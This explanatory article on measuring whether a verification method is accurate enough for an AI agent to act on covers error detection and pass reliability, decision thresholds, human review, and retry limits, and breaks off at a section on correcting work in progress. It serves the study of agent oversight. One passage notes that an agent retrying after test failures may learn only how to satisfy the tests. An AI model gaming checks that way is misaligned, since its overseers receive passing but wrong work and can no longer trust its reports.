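# How to tell whether a verification method is accurate enough for a type of task before an AI agent relies on it

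## What a check tells an agent, and how its accuracy is described

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a command line and acting on the results. Agents often check their work before they act on it. Suppose a company asks an agent for a script that merges duplicate customer records. The agent writes the script, rereads it and finds no faults. It can then run the script on the live database, or first get a better check, such as a trial on a copy or a review by a person. Finding no faults is some reason to run the script, but how strong a reason depends on how often the agent finds no faults in scripts that are wrong, and on how many of its scripts are wrong to begin with.

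Before the agent relies on its review, it needs to know whether this method of checking is accurate enough, on this type of task, for this decision. The same review might be good enough for a draft that a colleague will read anyway, but far too weak for a database change that nobody can undo.

The *solver* is the model or agent that produced the output. The *verifier* judges whether that output is right or wrong, and can be the same model, another model, a program or a person. A verifier gives a *pass* when it finds no error and a *flag* when it reports one. A *task class* is a set of tasks defined narrowly enough that one measured accuracy can describe them all. Merging records in one company's database might be a task class, but "coding" is almost certainly too broad. *Validation* means measuring a verifier's accuracy on a task class to decide whether it is high enough for a stated use.

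Validating a verifier requires a *reference label* for each case, which is a judgement of right or wrong from a source more trustworthy than the verifier. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied programming problems where the verifier was a set of ordinary unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and compare the results with expected ones. They took the reference label from a more comprehensive set of hidden tests. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work at a command line. They replayed each agent's commands up to the moment when it first had a complete solution, then ran the benchmark's official evaluator on that state. The timing matters because an agent may later repair its work, and a label taken from the repaired version would score the check against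 an output it was never applied to.

### Where a check gets its information

Checks differ a good deal in what they add to the solver's information. In *self-critique*, the solver judges its own output by reasoning alone, without new information. If the agent misread the request while writing the script, it may well misread it the same way while reviewing. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this "intrinsic" self-correction and distinguishes it from methods that use code interpreters, search engines or a different model.

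In a *tool-based self-check*, the solver still designs and runs the check, but an external tool produces the result. Luo and colleagues trace an example in which a model called GLM-5.2 had to finish a proof that addition is commutative. The proof was written in Coq, a language whose compiler accepts only valid proofs. The model filled every gap, then compiled the file. The compiler stopped at line 13 with an error, the model worked out which step had failed, and its second version compiled.

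Researchers use "self-verification" for two kinds of check, and an accuracy measured for one cannot be used for the other. Luo and colleagues count a check only if the agent obtains external evidence, and they disregard a bare "looks correct". Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use the same word for a model that reads its own answer and reasons about it without tools.

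A second model brings different habits of reasoning, but not necessarily new facts. The degree of difference matters because models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, as Lu and colleagues found. They therefore distinguish verifiers in the solver's model family from verifiers in other families. Executable tests do add new facts by showing what the code does when it runs, but only on the inputs that somebody thought to try. In the study by Stroebl and colleagues, one problem asked for code that returns only the positive numbers from a list. A solution that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

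Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee, because any proof that a proof checker accepts is valid. Stroebl and colleagues therefore class proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers, and unit tests and model judges as imperfect ones. But the guarantee covers only the statement as written, and a proof checker cannot check whether that statement captures what the user wanted.

Much simpler checks have the same limit. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) presents a program that inspects shell commands before they run, checking that the tool exists, the syntax parses, and the options are real. A command can meet all those conditions and still delete the wrong folder.

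### Four outcomes, and the rates that follow

Whatever the verifier is, setting its verdict against the reference label gives four cases.

| | Verifier passes it | Verifier flags it |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Correct pass | False alarm |
| **Output is wrong** | False pass | Detected error |

The rows give two rates. The *correct-pass rate* is the share of correct outputs that the verifier passes, and the *error detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that it flags. The *base error rate* is the share of all outputs that are wrong before any check, so it depends on the solver and the task class, not on the verifier.

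An agent that has just received a pass knows which column of the table the output is in, but not which row. To decide whether to rely on the output, it needs the *pass reliability*, the share of passed outputs that are correct, which is calculated from the first column. People easily confuse this with the correct-pass rate, but a correct-pass rate of 90% does not mean that a passed output has a 90% chance of being correct.

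Some checks return neither verdict because they crash or time out. Luo and colleagues put these cases in a separate column, while Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, count an invalid verdict as half a pass. When an agent must either act or hold back, it is sensible to score these cases by what the agent will do. If a timed-out check stops the agent, the timeout counts as a flag.

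### One verifier, two sets of outputs

Suppose a verifier detects 60% of errors and passes 90% of correct outputs, close to the averages of 61.43% and 90.25% that Luo and colleagues found across ten agents. It checks 1,000 outputs from a solver that is wrong 20% of the time, then 1,000 from a solver that is wrong 60% of the time.

| | 20% of outputs wrong | 60% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs passed | 720 of 800 | 360 of 400 |
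| Wrong outputs passed | 80 of 200 | 240 of 600 |
| Total passes | 800 | 600 |
| **Pass reliability** | **90%** | **60%** |
| Flags that are right | 120 of 200 (60%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |

The verifier is the same in both columns, but an agent that acts on every pass makes a mistake one time in ten in the first and four times in ten in the second. Flags, by contrast, become more trustworthy as errors become more common.

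With *e* for the base error rate, *d* for the error detection rate and *c* for the correct-pass rate, the general formula is

$$\text{pass reliability} = \frac{(1-e)\,c}{(1-e)\,c + e\,(1-d)}$$

A pass multiplies the odds that an output is correct by *c*/(1 − *d*), which here is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. The odds rise from 4:1 to 9:1 in the first case and from 2:3 to 3:2 in the second. The verifier contributes only this factor, and the rest of the final figure comes from the odds before the check.

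Lu and colleagues measure that contribution differently, as *verifier gain*, which is pass reliability minus the solver's accuracy without a check. The gain is 10 percentage points in the first case (from 80% to 90%) and 20 points in the second (from 40% to 60%). The check helps more in the second case, even though its pass is less reliable there, so a large gain alone doesn't justify acting on a pass.

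*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) reports counts that show this effect for a verifier based on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on three sets of competition mathematics problems. The verifier's detection rate was poor but fairly steady, at 13%, 16% and 17% of the errors in the three sets. The base error rate rose from 23% to 48% to 77%, and pass reliability fell from 79% to 57% to 24%. The second and third sets had only 40 and 30 problems, so their figures are rough. A verifier that detects more errors can also have less reliable passes. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, the small model Qwen3.5-9B caught more of its own errors than GPT-5.5 did, but its passes were right less than half as often because so few of its first attempts were correct.

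The worked example is simplified because it holds the verifier's two rates fixed while the base error rate changes. Zhou and colleagues used 15 models as both solvers and verifiers, and found that errors by stronger solvers are harder to detect and that verifiers recognise correct answers less often on hard problems. Changing the solver or moving to harder tasks will therefore probably change all three rates at once.

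The rates can also differ widely within what looks like a single type of task. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) examines programs that mark mathematical answers. One program rejected 19.1% of correct answers in a category of fractions and 50.0% in another category. An average of the two rates would be wrong for both categories, so each type of task should be defined narrowly.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

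Overall accuracy, the share of all a verifier's verdicts that are right, doesn't show how well it detects errors. In the case with 20% of outputs wrong, the verifier above gets 840 of 1,000 verdicts right (84%), with 720 correct passes and 120 detected errors. A verifier that passes everything without looking gets 800 right (80%), but it detects no errors, and its pass doesn't change the odds that an output is correct.

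Overall accuracy can also rank verifiers in the wrong order. Suppose a stricter verifier detects 95% of errors but passes only 75% of correct outputs. It judges 790 of 1,000 outputs correctly, fewer than the verifier that passes everything without checking. Yet 600 of the 610 outputs it passes are correct, or 98%. An agent about to do something irreversible should prefer it to either of the others, if 200 false alarms are acceptable.

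The Llama verifier is a real example of overall accuracy making a check look better than it is. On the easiest of its three problem sets, it was 80% accurate overall but passed 100 of the 115 wrong answers. A verifier that passed every answer would have been 77% accurate.

Zhou and colleagues use *balanced accuracy*, the plain average of the error detection rate and the correct-pass rate. A verifier that passes everything scores only 50% on this measure, but the average doesn't show which of the two rates is lower. For example, a verifier that detects 60% of errors and passes 90% of correct outputs scores 75%, and so does one with those rates swapped. If 20% of outputs are wrong, the first has a pass reliability of 90% and the second 96%.

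Quoting only the better of the two rates is worse still. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests how well models write programs that judge agents' work. On one group of tasks, the programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 0.0% of the attack cases but only 23.0% of the valid solutions. A program that rejects everything would also accept no attacks. Anyone describing a verifier needs to give both rates, and readers also need the base error rate to work out how likely it is that work that passes is correct.

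### "False positive" has two opposite meanings

Stroebl and colleagues define a false positive as a wrong solution that passes the verifier, and Lu and colleagues define their false positive rate the same way. Althoubi uses the term for a valid command that the checking program rejects, so his "10.0% false-positive rate" means that the program rejects one in ten valid commands. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), which deals with guards that block an agent's action when the data behind it may have changed, also uses the term for blocking a harmless action.

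Neither usage is a mistake. "Positive" can mean that the output was accepted or that the alarm went off, and medical testing follows the second convention. But a reader who mixes them up will take a nuisance for a hazard, or a hazard for a nuisance. *False pass* (a wrong output that the verifier passes) and *false alarm* (a correct output that it flags) leave no room for this, and they replace "false positive" from here on. The words "recall" and "precision" switch meaning along with it:

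| Term used here | Lu and colleagues | Althoubi | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection rate | 1 − false positive rate | Recall | Error detection rate |
| Correct-pass rate | True positive rate | 1 − false positive rate | Correct pass rate |
| Pass reliability | Precision | – | Verification pass reliability |
| Share of flags that are right | – | Precision | Error-signal precision |

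Under either meaning, precision depends on the base error rate, so a benchmark figure may not hold elsewhere. Althoubi reports a precision of 0.975, meaning that nearly every command his program rejected was invalid. His benchmark contains four invalid commands for every valid one. If an agent instead got one command in twenty wrong, and the program kept its detection rate of 95.8% and false-alarm rate of 10.0%, it would flag about 48 invalid commands and 95 valid ones out of 1,000. Only about a third of its flags would be right.

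## How accurate a check must be for a given decision

An agent that has just received a pass can act on the output or hold back. Let *B* be the gain from acting on a correct output and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one, and let holding back count as zero. If *p* is the pass reliability, acting on a pass brings *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. That is positive only when

$$p > \frac{L}{L+B}$$

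The reliability the agent needs depends only on the ratio of *L* to *B*. If a bad merge of customer records does nine times as much harm as a good merge does good, the agent needs passes that are more than 90% reliable. If it does 99 times as much harm, they must be more than 99% reliable. In the 1,000-output example, the verifier's passes were 90% reliable when the solver was wrong 20% of the time. Acting on those passes would break even at *L* = 9*B* and lose an average of 9*B* per pass at *L* = 99*B*.

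Both *B* and *L* are measured relative to waiting, so they change if waiting also loses money. Suppose *B* = 1 and *L* = 9 when waiting costs nothing. If waiting instead costs 1 in duplicate invoices, whether the script is right or wrong, *B* rises to 2 and *L* falls to 8, which lowers the threshold from 90% to 80%.

Doctors have had a version of this rule since 1975, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. Their "therapeutic threshold" is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. It varies widely with the stakes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy. For an agent, the equivalent threshold is the probability that its output is correct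 at which acting and not acting are equally good. A database merge that nobody can undo is closer to chemotherapy, so its threshold should be high.

### Adding a human reviewer

Often the agent has another option, which is to ask a person to look first. Suppose a review costs *h*, and the reviewer catches every error and approves every correct output. Sending a pass to review then brings *pB* − *h* on average, while acting at once brings *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*. The *pB* cancels, so the agent should skip the review only when

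$$(1-p)\,L < h$$

With *L* = 50 and *h* = 2, the share of wrong passes must be below 4%. *B* cancels out because the agent can use the correct outputs either way.

*B* does affect whether a review is worthwhile, because reviewing is better than holding back only when *pB* is more than *h*. If *B* = 10, pass reliability must be above 20%. So the agent should drop the output if reliability is below 20%, ask for a review if it is between 20% and 96%, and act at once if it is above 96%. Without a reviewer, the agent should act above 83% and drop the output below that.

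Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, found the same pattern for diagnostic tests. When the probability of disease is below a "testing threshold", the doctor withholds treatment without testing. When it is above a "test-treatment threshold", the doctor treats without testing. The test is worth doing only between the two thresholds, and the gap between them depends on how accurate and how costly the test is. In the example here, the gap closes once a review costs more than about 8.3, and the agent then does better to ignore the reviewer.

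Real reviewers miss things. Suppose the reviewer catches a share *r* of the wrong outputs and approves a share *a* of the correct ones. Acting at once is now better than review when

$$(1-p)\,r\,L < h + p\,(1-a)\,B$$

The left side is the loss the reviewer would prevent. The right side is the fee plus the value of the good work the reviewer would wrongly stop. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors and approves 95% of correct outputs, the agent should skip the review whenever fewer than 6.2% of passes are wrong, rather than 4%. A less accurate reviewer makes the review less worthwhile, even though the agent's own work is no safer.

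The lower threshold moves much further, from 20% to about 62%. A perfect reviewer can pick out the useful outputs even when most are wrong, but this one lets through too many errors for that to be worthwhile.

The value of *r* must be measured on outputs that the verifier has already passed. Someone who catches 80% of errors in general may catch far fewer of those that got past a verifier, because those errors are likely to be subtle and because the person may read less carefully after seeing a pass. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives related advice for AI models that support decisions on drugs. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that where a person is involved, companies evaluate the person and the model as a team instead of testing the model alone.

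### From a tolerated share of errors to a detection rate

Each of these rules gives a largest tolerable share of wrong passes, *t*. Without a reviewer it is *B*/(*L* + *B*). With a perfect reviewer it is *h*/*L*, if that is smaller. But *t* describes the passes, and a developer choosing a verifier needs to know what share of errors it must detect. With *e* for the base error rate, *d* for the error detection rate and *c* for the correct-pass rate, rearranging the formula for pass reliability gives

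$$1-d \;\le\; \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{1-e}{e}\cdot c$$

Here 1 − *d* is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier passes. If the solver is wrong 20% of the time, the verifier passes 90% of correct outputs, and the tolerance is 1%, the right side is 1/99 × 4 × 0.9, or about 0.036. The verifier may then pass at most about 3.6% of wrong outputs, so it must detect at least about 96.4% of them.

The table gives the detection rate needed for other cases, again with 90% of correct outputs passing.

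| Tolerated share of wrong passes | 5% of outputs wrong before the check | 20% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none needed | 60.0% | 93.3% |
| 4% | 28.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| 1% | 82.7% | 96.4% | 99.4% |
| 0.1% | 98.3% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

Luo and colleagues found an average of about 61% for command-line agents checking their own work. If the solver is wrong 20% of the time, that would be barely enough for a tolerance of 10% and far too low for a tolerance of 1%. At 1%, a pass has to multiply the odds that an output is correct by about 25, but a pass from a verifier with 60% detection multiplies them by only 2.25.

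A better solver can help as much as a better verifier. Cutting the base error rate from 20% to 5% lowers the required detection rate from 96.4% to 82.7%. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger solvers' errors tend to be harder to detect, so some of that benefit may disappear in practice.

A verifier that rejects more correct outputs must also catch a larger share of the wrong ones. If it passes only half of the correct outputs, the required detection rate rises to 98.0%, because fewer correct passes remain to outnumber the wrong ones. A developer therefore needs to account for false alarms when setting the detection target.

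### When a check is worth running

A check is useful only if its result can change what the agent does. A volume from the National Academies Press illustrates this with an exercise test that puts the probability of disease at 98% if the result is abnormal and 76% if it is normal. A doctor who treats at any probability above 70% would treat the patient either way.

In the case where 20% of outputs are wrong, an output is 90% likely to be correct if the familiar verifier passes it and 40% likely if the verifier flags it. If the threshold for acting is 99%, the agent should not act even after a pass, and if the threshold is 33%, it should act even after a flag. The verifier's result alone can change the decision only when the threshold is between 40% and 90%, which means losses between about 0.67*B* and 9*B*. Outside that range, the check can still help as one step in a longer process, for instance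 to select which outputs go to a reviewer.

False alarms set the lower limit. Out of 1,000 outputs, the verifier stops 120 wrong ones and 80 correct ones. Compared with acting on every output, using the verifier prevents 120*L* in losses from wrong outputs but gives up 80*B* in gains from correct ones. If *L* is half of *B*, it prevents 60*B* in losses but gives up 80*B* in gains, so the agent would do better without it.

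This gets worse as the solver improves. If only 2% of outputs are wrong and the verifier's rates stay the same, it stops 12 wrong outputs and 98 correct ones per thousand. *L* must then be more than about eight times *B* for the errors caught to outweigh the false alarms, even before counting the resources needed to run the check. If flagged outputs go to a reviewer instead of being discarded, each false alarm adds a loss of *h* instead of *B*, but each correct flag also adds *h*.

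*Decision curve analysis*, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 for medical tests and prediction models, does this accounting over a range of stakes. Its central quantity is net benefit, which *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* defines as the benefit from true positives minus the harm from false positives, weighted by the odds at the treatment threshold. For an agent those odds are *L*/*B*, so the net benefit per output, in units of *B*, is

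$$\text{net benefit} = (1-e)\,c - e\,(1-d)\,\frac{L}{B}$$

Analysts compare this figure with the results of treating everybody and treating nobody. The table below shows the same comparison per 1,000 outputs when 20% are wrong. Never acting always scores zero. The lenient verifier is the one used so far, and the strict verifier is the earlier alternative, which detects 95% of errors but passes only 75% of correct outputs.

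| *L*/*B* | Pass reliability needed | Act on everything | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | **700** | 680 | 595 |
| 1 | 50% | 600 | **640** | 590 |
| 3 | 75% | 200 | 480 | **570** |
| 9 | 90% | −1,000 | 0 | **510** |
| 20 | 95% | −3,200 | −880 | **400** |
| 99 | 99% | −19,000 | −7,200 | −390 |

The strict verifier is more useful than the lenient one once *L* exceeds about 1.7*B*, and it remains worth using until *L* reaches 60*B*. Beyond that, the agent should not act on either verifier's result. Choosing by overall accuracy would mean using the lenient verifier whatever the stakes. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, stress the difference between a prediction model's accuracy and its usefulness.

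They also adapt the method to case-control studies, in which researchers choose how many sick and healthy people to include, so the proportion of sick people doesn't show how common the disease is. A validation set with extra errors added on purpose has the same problem. It can provide values for *c* and *d*, but *e* has to come from the agent's ordinary work.

### When nobody knows the losses

All of this requires a value for *L*, which is usually unknown. Medicine has not solved this problem either. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that, despite several attempts, there is no consensus on how to determine the therapeutic threshold, which shifts with the patient's condition and with how doctors and patients weigh the risks. If doctors can't agree on how much harm comes from leaving a known disease untreated, a software team is unlikely to put an exact figure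 on the harm from a corrupted customer database.

One practical attraction of decision curves, according to Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, is that analysts can draw them from a data set alone, without the outside data on costs and preferences that a full decision analysis normally requires. Somebody still has to judge which range of thresholds is realistic, but a range is much easier to agree on than a single threshold.

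Suppose the team thinks the loss from a bad merge is between 5 and 40 times the gain from a good one. The strict verifier is the best choice across that range, so a more precise estimate wouldn't change the decision. If the range is instead 30 to 200, the best choice changes at 60, so the team only needs to determine whether the loss is above or below 60*B*. If it can't, the cautious choice is to hold back the merge or get it reviewed.

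The same method works for the reviewer. If 1% of passes are wrong and a perfect review costs 2, the break-even value of *L* is 2/0.01, or 200. The team then only has to judge whether wrong merges would cost more or less than 200 each on average, instead of estimating *L* from nothing.

People can often state the ratio even when they can't state the loss. A manager who would delay 20 good merges to stop one bad one is treating *L* as about 20*B*, though an answer given in a meeting is only a starting point. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* tests a similar approach, in which clinicians weigh harms and benefits intuitively.

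*L* is the average loss over all the wrong outputs that pass, so a few severe errors can raise it far above the usual loss. If 95% of bad merges cost 10 to repair and 5% destroy records worth 2,000, the usual loss is 10, but the average is about 110. With a review cost of 2, using the average instead of the usual loss lowers the tolerated share of wrong passes from 20% to 1.8%. A range for *L* based on the errors people remember will probably leave out the rare, large losses that make up most of the average.

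A single *L* also hides differences between kinds of error. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) makes a related criticism of the medical model, arguing that it often does not fit the most common clinical problems because the definition of the disease already includes the health outcome. For an agent's output, "wrong" can be just as hard to separate from the damage, since a script that misspells a log message and a script that drops a table both count as wrong. The solution is to multiply the share of passes with each kind of error by that error's loss, add up the results, and compare the total with *h*.

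The threshold rule assumes many decisions, with gains on some making up for losses on others. A positive average is a poor guide when a single loss could be irrecoverable, such as a wrong command destroying the only copy of a company's data. Checking an agent's output also differs from testing for a disease, because the agent may revise its output until the verifier passes it.

### Defining the job of the check

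Engineers who rely on computer simulations ask what the result is for before they consider any of these numbers. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for deciding whether a simulation is credible enough to support a claim about a medical device. The standard starts from the *context of use*, which Pathmanathan (2024) paraphrases in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices* as the model's role and scope in answering a particular question.

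The FDA's 2025 guidance adopts this idea for AI models, along with a definition of *model risk*, which depends on how much the decision rests on the model compared with other evidence (model influence) and how bad a wrong decision would be (decision consequence). In one of its two invented examples, an AI model alone decides which participants in a drug trial can go home after a dose that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, an AI system inspects the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug, but the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch. The consequence is still high, but the FDA rates the influence as low and the risk as medium.

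An agent defines a check's context of use by writing down, before any measurement, what a pass will permit and what other evidence will be considered alongside it. Running a merge on the live database if the agent's own tests pass is a different context of use from sending the merge to a colleague if they pass, even when the tests are identical.

The vial example also shows how easily a team can overrate a second check. Measuring a sample will reveal a fault that affects a whole batch, but only the AI system can stop a single badly filled vial outside the sample. Similarly, spot checks on an agent's work may reveal a general problem, but they won't catch an error in an action that nobody checked.

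The FDA wants stricter acceptance criteria for riskier models, but the engineering approach doesn't convert a rating of "high" into a detection rate such as 96.4%, so the threshold rule is needed to calculate one. The engineering approach also may not fully apply to AI agents. V&V 40 and the FDA's final guidance for devices, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), both deal with physics-based models. A simulation of blood flow through a heart valve has equations that engineers can inspect and a narrow set of inputs, whereas an agent may meet a request unlike anything in its validation set.

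The AI guidance is not settled policy either. It is non-binding, and in mid-2026 the agency's page on *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed it as a draft. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the departures of the commissioner and the chief AI officer have left the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. The agency's device centre has begun to consider systems with open-ended inputs. A discussion paper from August 2026, summarised in Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), proposes rating risk by how independently a device acts and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. It acknowledges that nobody can test every input and states that it is not guidance.

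The 2025 draft is most useful for its options when a model falls short, which apply to an agent's verifier with little change. The team can add independent evidence, such as a trial run on a copy of the database, so that the decision depends less on the verifier's pass. It can validate the verifier more rigorously, or replace it. It can add controls that limit the damage, which lowers *L* without making the verifier more accurate. Or it can use the check for a lower-stakes task, such as screening drafts for a colleague, where a tolerance of 10% is enough.

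## What changes when an agent retries or revises because of a verdict

So far the agent has checked each output once and then either acted on it or held back, but many agents do more with a verdict. If a check flags the merge script, the agent can discard it, write another, and repeat until one passes. A check can also run while the agent is working and interrupt it when the work seems to be going wrong.

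A check that is good enough for one use can be useless or harmful in another. For a single verdict, the relevant figure is pass reliability. An agent that retries also needs to know how reliable a pass is on problems it has already failed, which tend to be the hard ones. If the check interrupts work in progress, the outcome depends on both whether the check was right and how the agent reacts.

### Retrying until something passes

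Suppose an agent can attempt one problem any number of times, its attempts are independent, and it submits the first output that passes. As before, *e* is the share of wrong attempts, *d* the error detection rate and *c* the correct-pass rate, but here all three describe only this problem. An attempt is correct and passes with probability (1 − *e*)*c*, and is wrong and passes with probability *e*(1 − *d*). Their sum, *s*, is the probability that an attempt passes.

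The agent reaches attempt *k* only if the check flagged the previous *k* − 1 attempts, which has probability (1 − *s*)^(*k*−1). Adding up the chances of a correct pass over *N* attempts gives

$$P(\text{correct output submitted}) = \frac{(1-e)\,c}{s}\,\bigl(1-(1-s)^N\bigr)$$

The fraction is the pass reliability on this problem, and the bracketed term is the chance that at least one attempt has passed. More attempts bring the bracketed term closer to 1 without changing the fraction, so accuracy on this problem approaches the pass reliability but can't exceed it.

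Suppose an agent uses the verifier that detects 60% of errors and passes 90% of correct outputs on a problem it gets wrong 20% of the time, and retries until an output passes. The probability that it has submitted a correct output is 72% after one attempt, 86.4% after two and 89.3% after three, and approaches 90%. The probability that it has submitted a wrong output also rises, from 8% after one attempt towards 10%. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* that retrying until a pass takes 1/*s* attempts on average, where *s* is the probability that an attempt passes. Here the average is only 1.25 attempts.

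With a single attempt, the check lowers the success rate, because the agent would be right 80% of the time if it submitted everything. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports the same effect in a coding agent working on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Filtering one attempt per issue through a language-model verifier cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. That comparison counts a withheld patch the same as a wrong one.

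The limit also explains why Lu and colleagues, in their study of 37 models, measured verifiers by verifier gain (pass reliability minus unchecked accuracy). This gain is the most that retrying until a pass could add to accuracy. But that reasoning applies to one problem or to many problems that are all alike, and people usually calculate the gain from rates pooled over a set of tasks.

### Why pooled figures overstate the benefit

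Suppose the same verifier checks a solver that is right 80% of the time on half of its problems and never right on the other half. Across 1,000 first attempts, 500 on each half, the solver produces 400 correct outputs, and the verifier passes 360 of them. The verifier also passes 40 of the 100 wrong outputs on the easier half and 200 of the 500 on the other half. Pooled pass reliability is 360 out of 600, or 60%. The solver is right 40% of the time without a check, so the verifier gain appears to be 20 points.

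If the agent retries until something passes, it is 90% accurate on the easier half of the problems and 0% accurate on the harder half, for an average of 45%, a gain of 5 points. The pooled figure is wrong because it weights problems by how many passes they produce, and the easier half produces two-thirds of first-attempt passes. With unlimited retries, every problem ends in exactly one pass, so the two halves count equally.

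| Attempts allowed | Correct output submitted | Wrong output submitted | Nothing passes | Reliability of passes on the last attempt allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% | 60% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 36.8% | 20.0% | 36% |
| 3 | 44.6% | 44.2% | 11.2% | 16% |
| No limit | 45.0% | 55.0% | 0% | – |

The last column matters most to an agent deciding whether to go on. A flag on the first attempt is evidence that the problem is one of the impossible ones, so a pass on the second attempt is less reliable than a pass on the first, even though the verifier and the text of its verdict are the same. The agent should therefore apply the threshold rule to each attempt number separately, acting only if pass reliability for that attempt exceeds *L*/(*L* + *B*). If a wrong output does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 50%, and the agent should give up after one flag.

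A stricter verifier helps here, but only with a cap on attempts. The earlier alternative, which detects 95% of errors and passes 75% of correct outputs, would give 46.3% correct and 7.9% wrong submissions after three attempts. That is slightly more correct work than the lenient verifier passes, and less than a fifth of the wrong work. Without a cap, the strict verifier, like the lenient one, eventually passes a wrong output on every impossible problem, after 20 attempts on average.

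### The evidence on retry limits

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early source on the gap between producing a correct answer and picking it out, found that common ways of choosing among many samples don't always keep improving as the number of samples grows. Later that year, Stroebl and colleagues showed why an imperfect verifier limits how much retrying can help. Their programming problems came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short tasks.

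If a strong model's single attempt is correct more often than a weak model's attempts that pass verification, the weak model can't match the strong one by retrying, even with unlimited computing power. For this reason, several weaker models couldn't match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy on HumanEval+ by retrying.

They also asked how many attempts an agent should make when wrong submissions are penalized. For each task they drew 200 samples, gave a correct submission a reward of 1, subtracted a penalty of 0 to 8 for a wrong one, and scored a task with no pass as 0. With a penalty of 4, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four models. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. The calculations gave computing time no penalty, so the limit on attempts came entirely from false passes on harder tasks.

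The HumanEval+ tasks were split much as in the invented example. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, Stroebl and colleagues estimate that 58% of the tasks were easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% were hard, with 13% correct. The unit tests passed every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures imply an unchecked accuracy of 56% and a pooled pass reliability of 84%, but a retry limit of only 72%. Passes would be 84% reliable on the first attempt, 58% on the second and 42% on the third. This calculation probably makes retrying look slightly better than it is, because it treats all the hard tasks as equally hard.

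With more attempts, the share of passes that were wrong climbed steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command families. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive explanation for the difference. The models are now old, and the tasks are short. The ceiling follows from the arithmetic regardless of the model, but a cap of five attempts is a result for these models and tests and shouldn't be copied to other work.

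In October 2026, Iyengar extended the analysis from the limit of infinitely many attempts to any finite number, including attempts by several different models. His method, SPLIT, uses a small labelled pilot to estimate how hard each task is and how the verifier behaves on it, then chooses the number of attempts and the amount of checking. On tasks outside the pilot, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule he tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost 2.5 points or more in at least one case.

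The paper also measures the error that pooling causes with real verifiers. Eight language models judged answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Iyengar compared asking one randomly chosen judge with taking the majority of nine such calls. With 64 attempts per question, the extra calls raised the share of correct submissions by 4.8 points. The forecast gain was 10.0 points using pooled judge accuracy and 4.6 using each question's own rates. The judges were more likely to accept both right and wrong answers on easier questions, and pooled accuracy doesn't reflect that difference.

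On the mathematics set MATH-500, nine calls were no better than one. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote mostly confirmed the mistake. A majority vote is worthwhile only if it raises the acceptance of correct answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones. On MATH-500 it raised the acceptance of correct answers by a factor of 1.026 and of wrong answers by a factor of 1.052.

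Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' passing answers are more often wrong, while Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong answers pass more often, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval+. Both can be true because the first is a share of passing answers and the second is a share of wrong answers. If a weak solver is wrong 80% of the time and 5% of its errors pass, there are 4 wrong passes for every 20 correct ones. If a strong solver is wrong 10% of the time and 30% of its errors pass, there are 3 for every 90. The strong solver's accuracy limit under retries is higher, but the verifier contributes less to it.

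SPLIT has some limitations as a guide for agents. Iyengar used only published samples, simulated some of his verifiers, and could test at most 16 further attempts per issue for software agents. The formula also assumes that attempts on a task are independent, which is false when the agent reads the error message before trying again. An agent can do better than the formula predicts if it learns from a compiler error, but could do worse if it learns only how to satisfy the tests. A team can find out which is happening by labelling the passes from second and third attempts separately.

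### Correcting work in progress

A check that interrupts an agent to steer its work can make the agent fail at a task it was going to complete successfully. A filter can withhold a good output, but it doesn't change the output.

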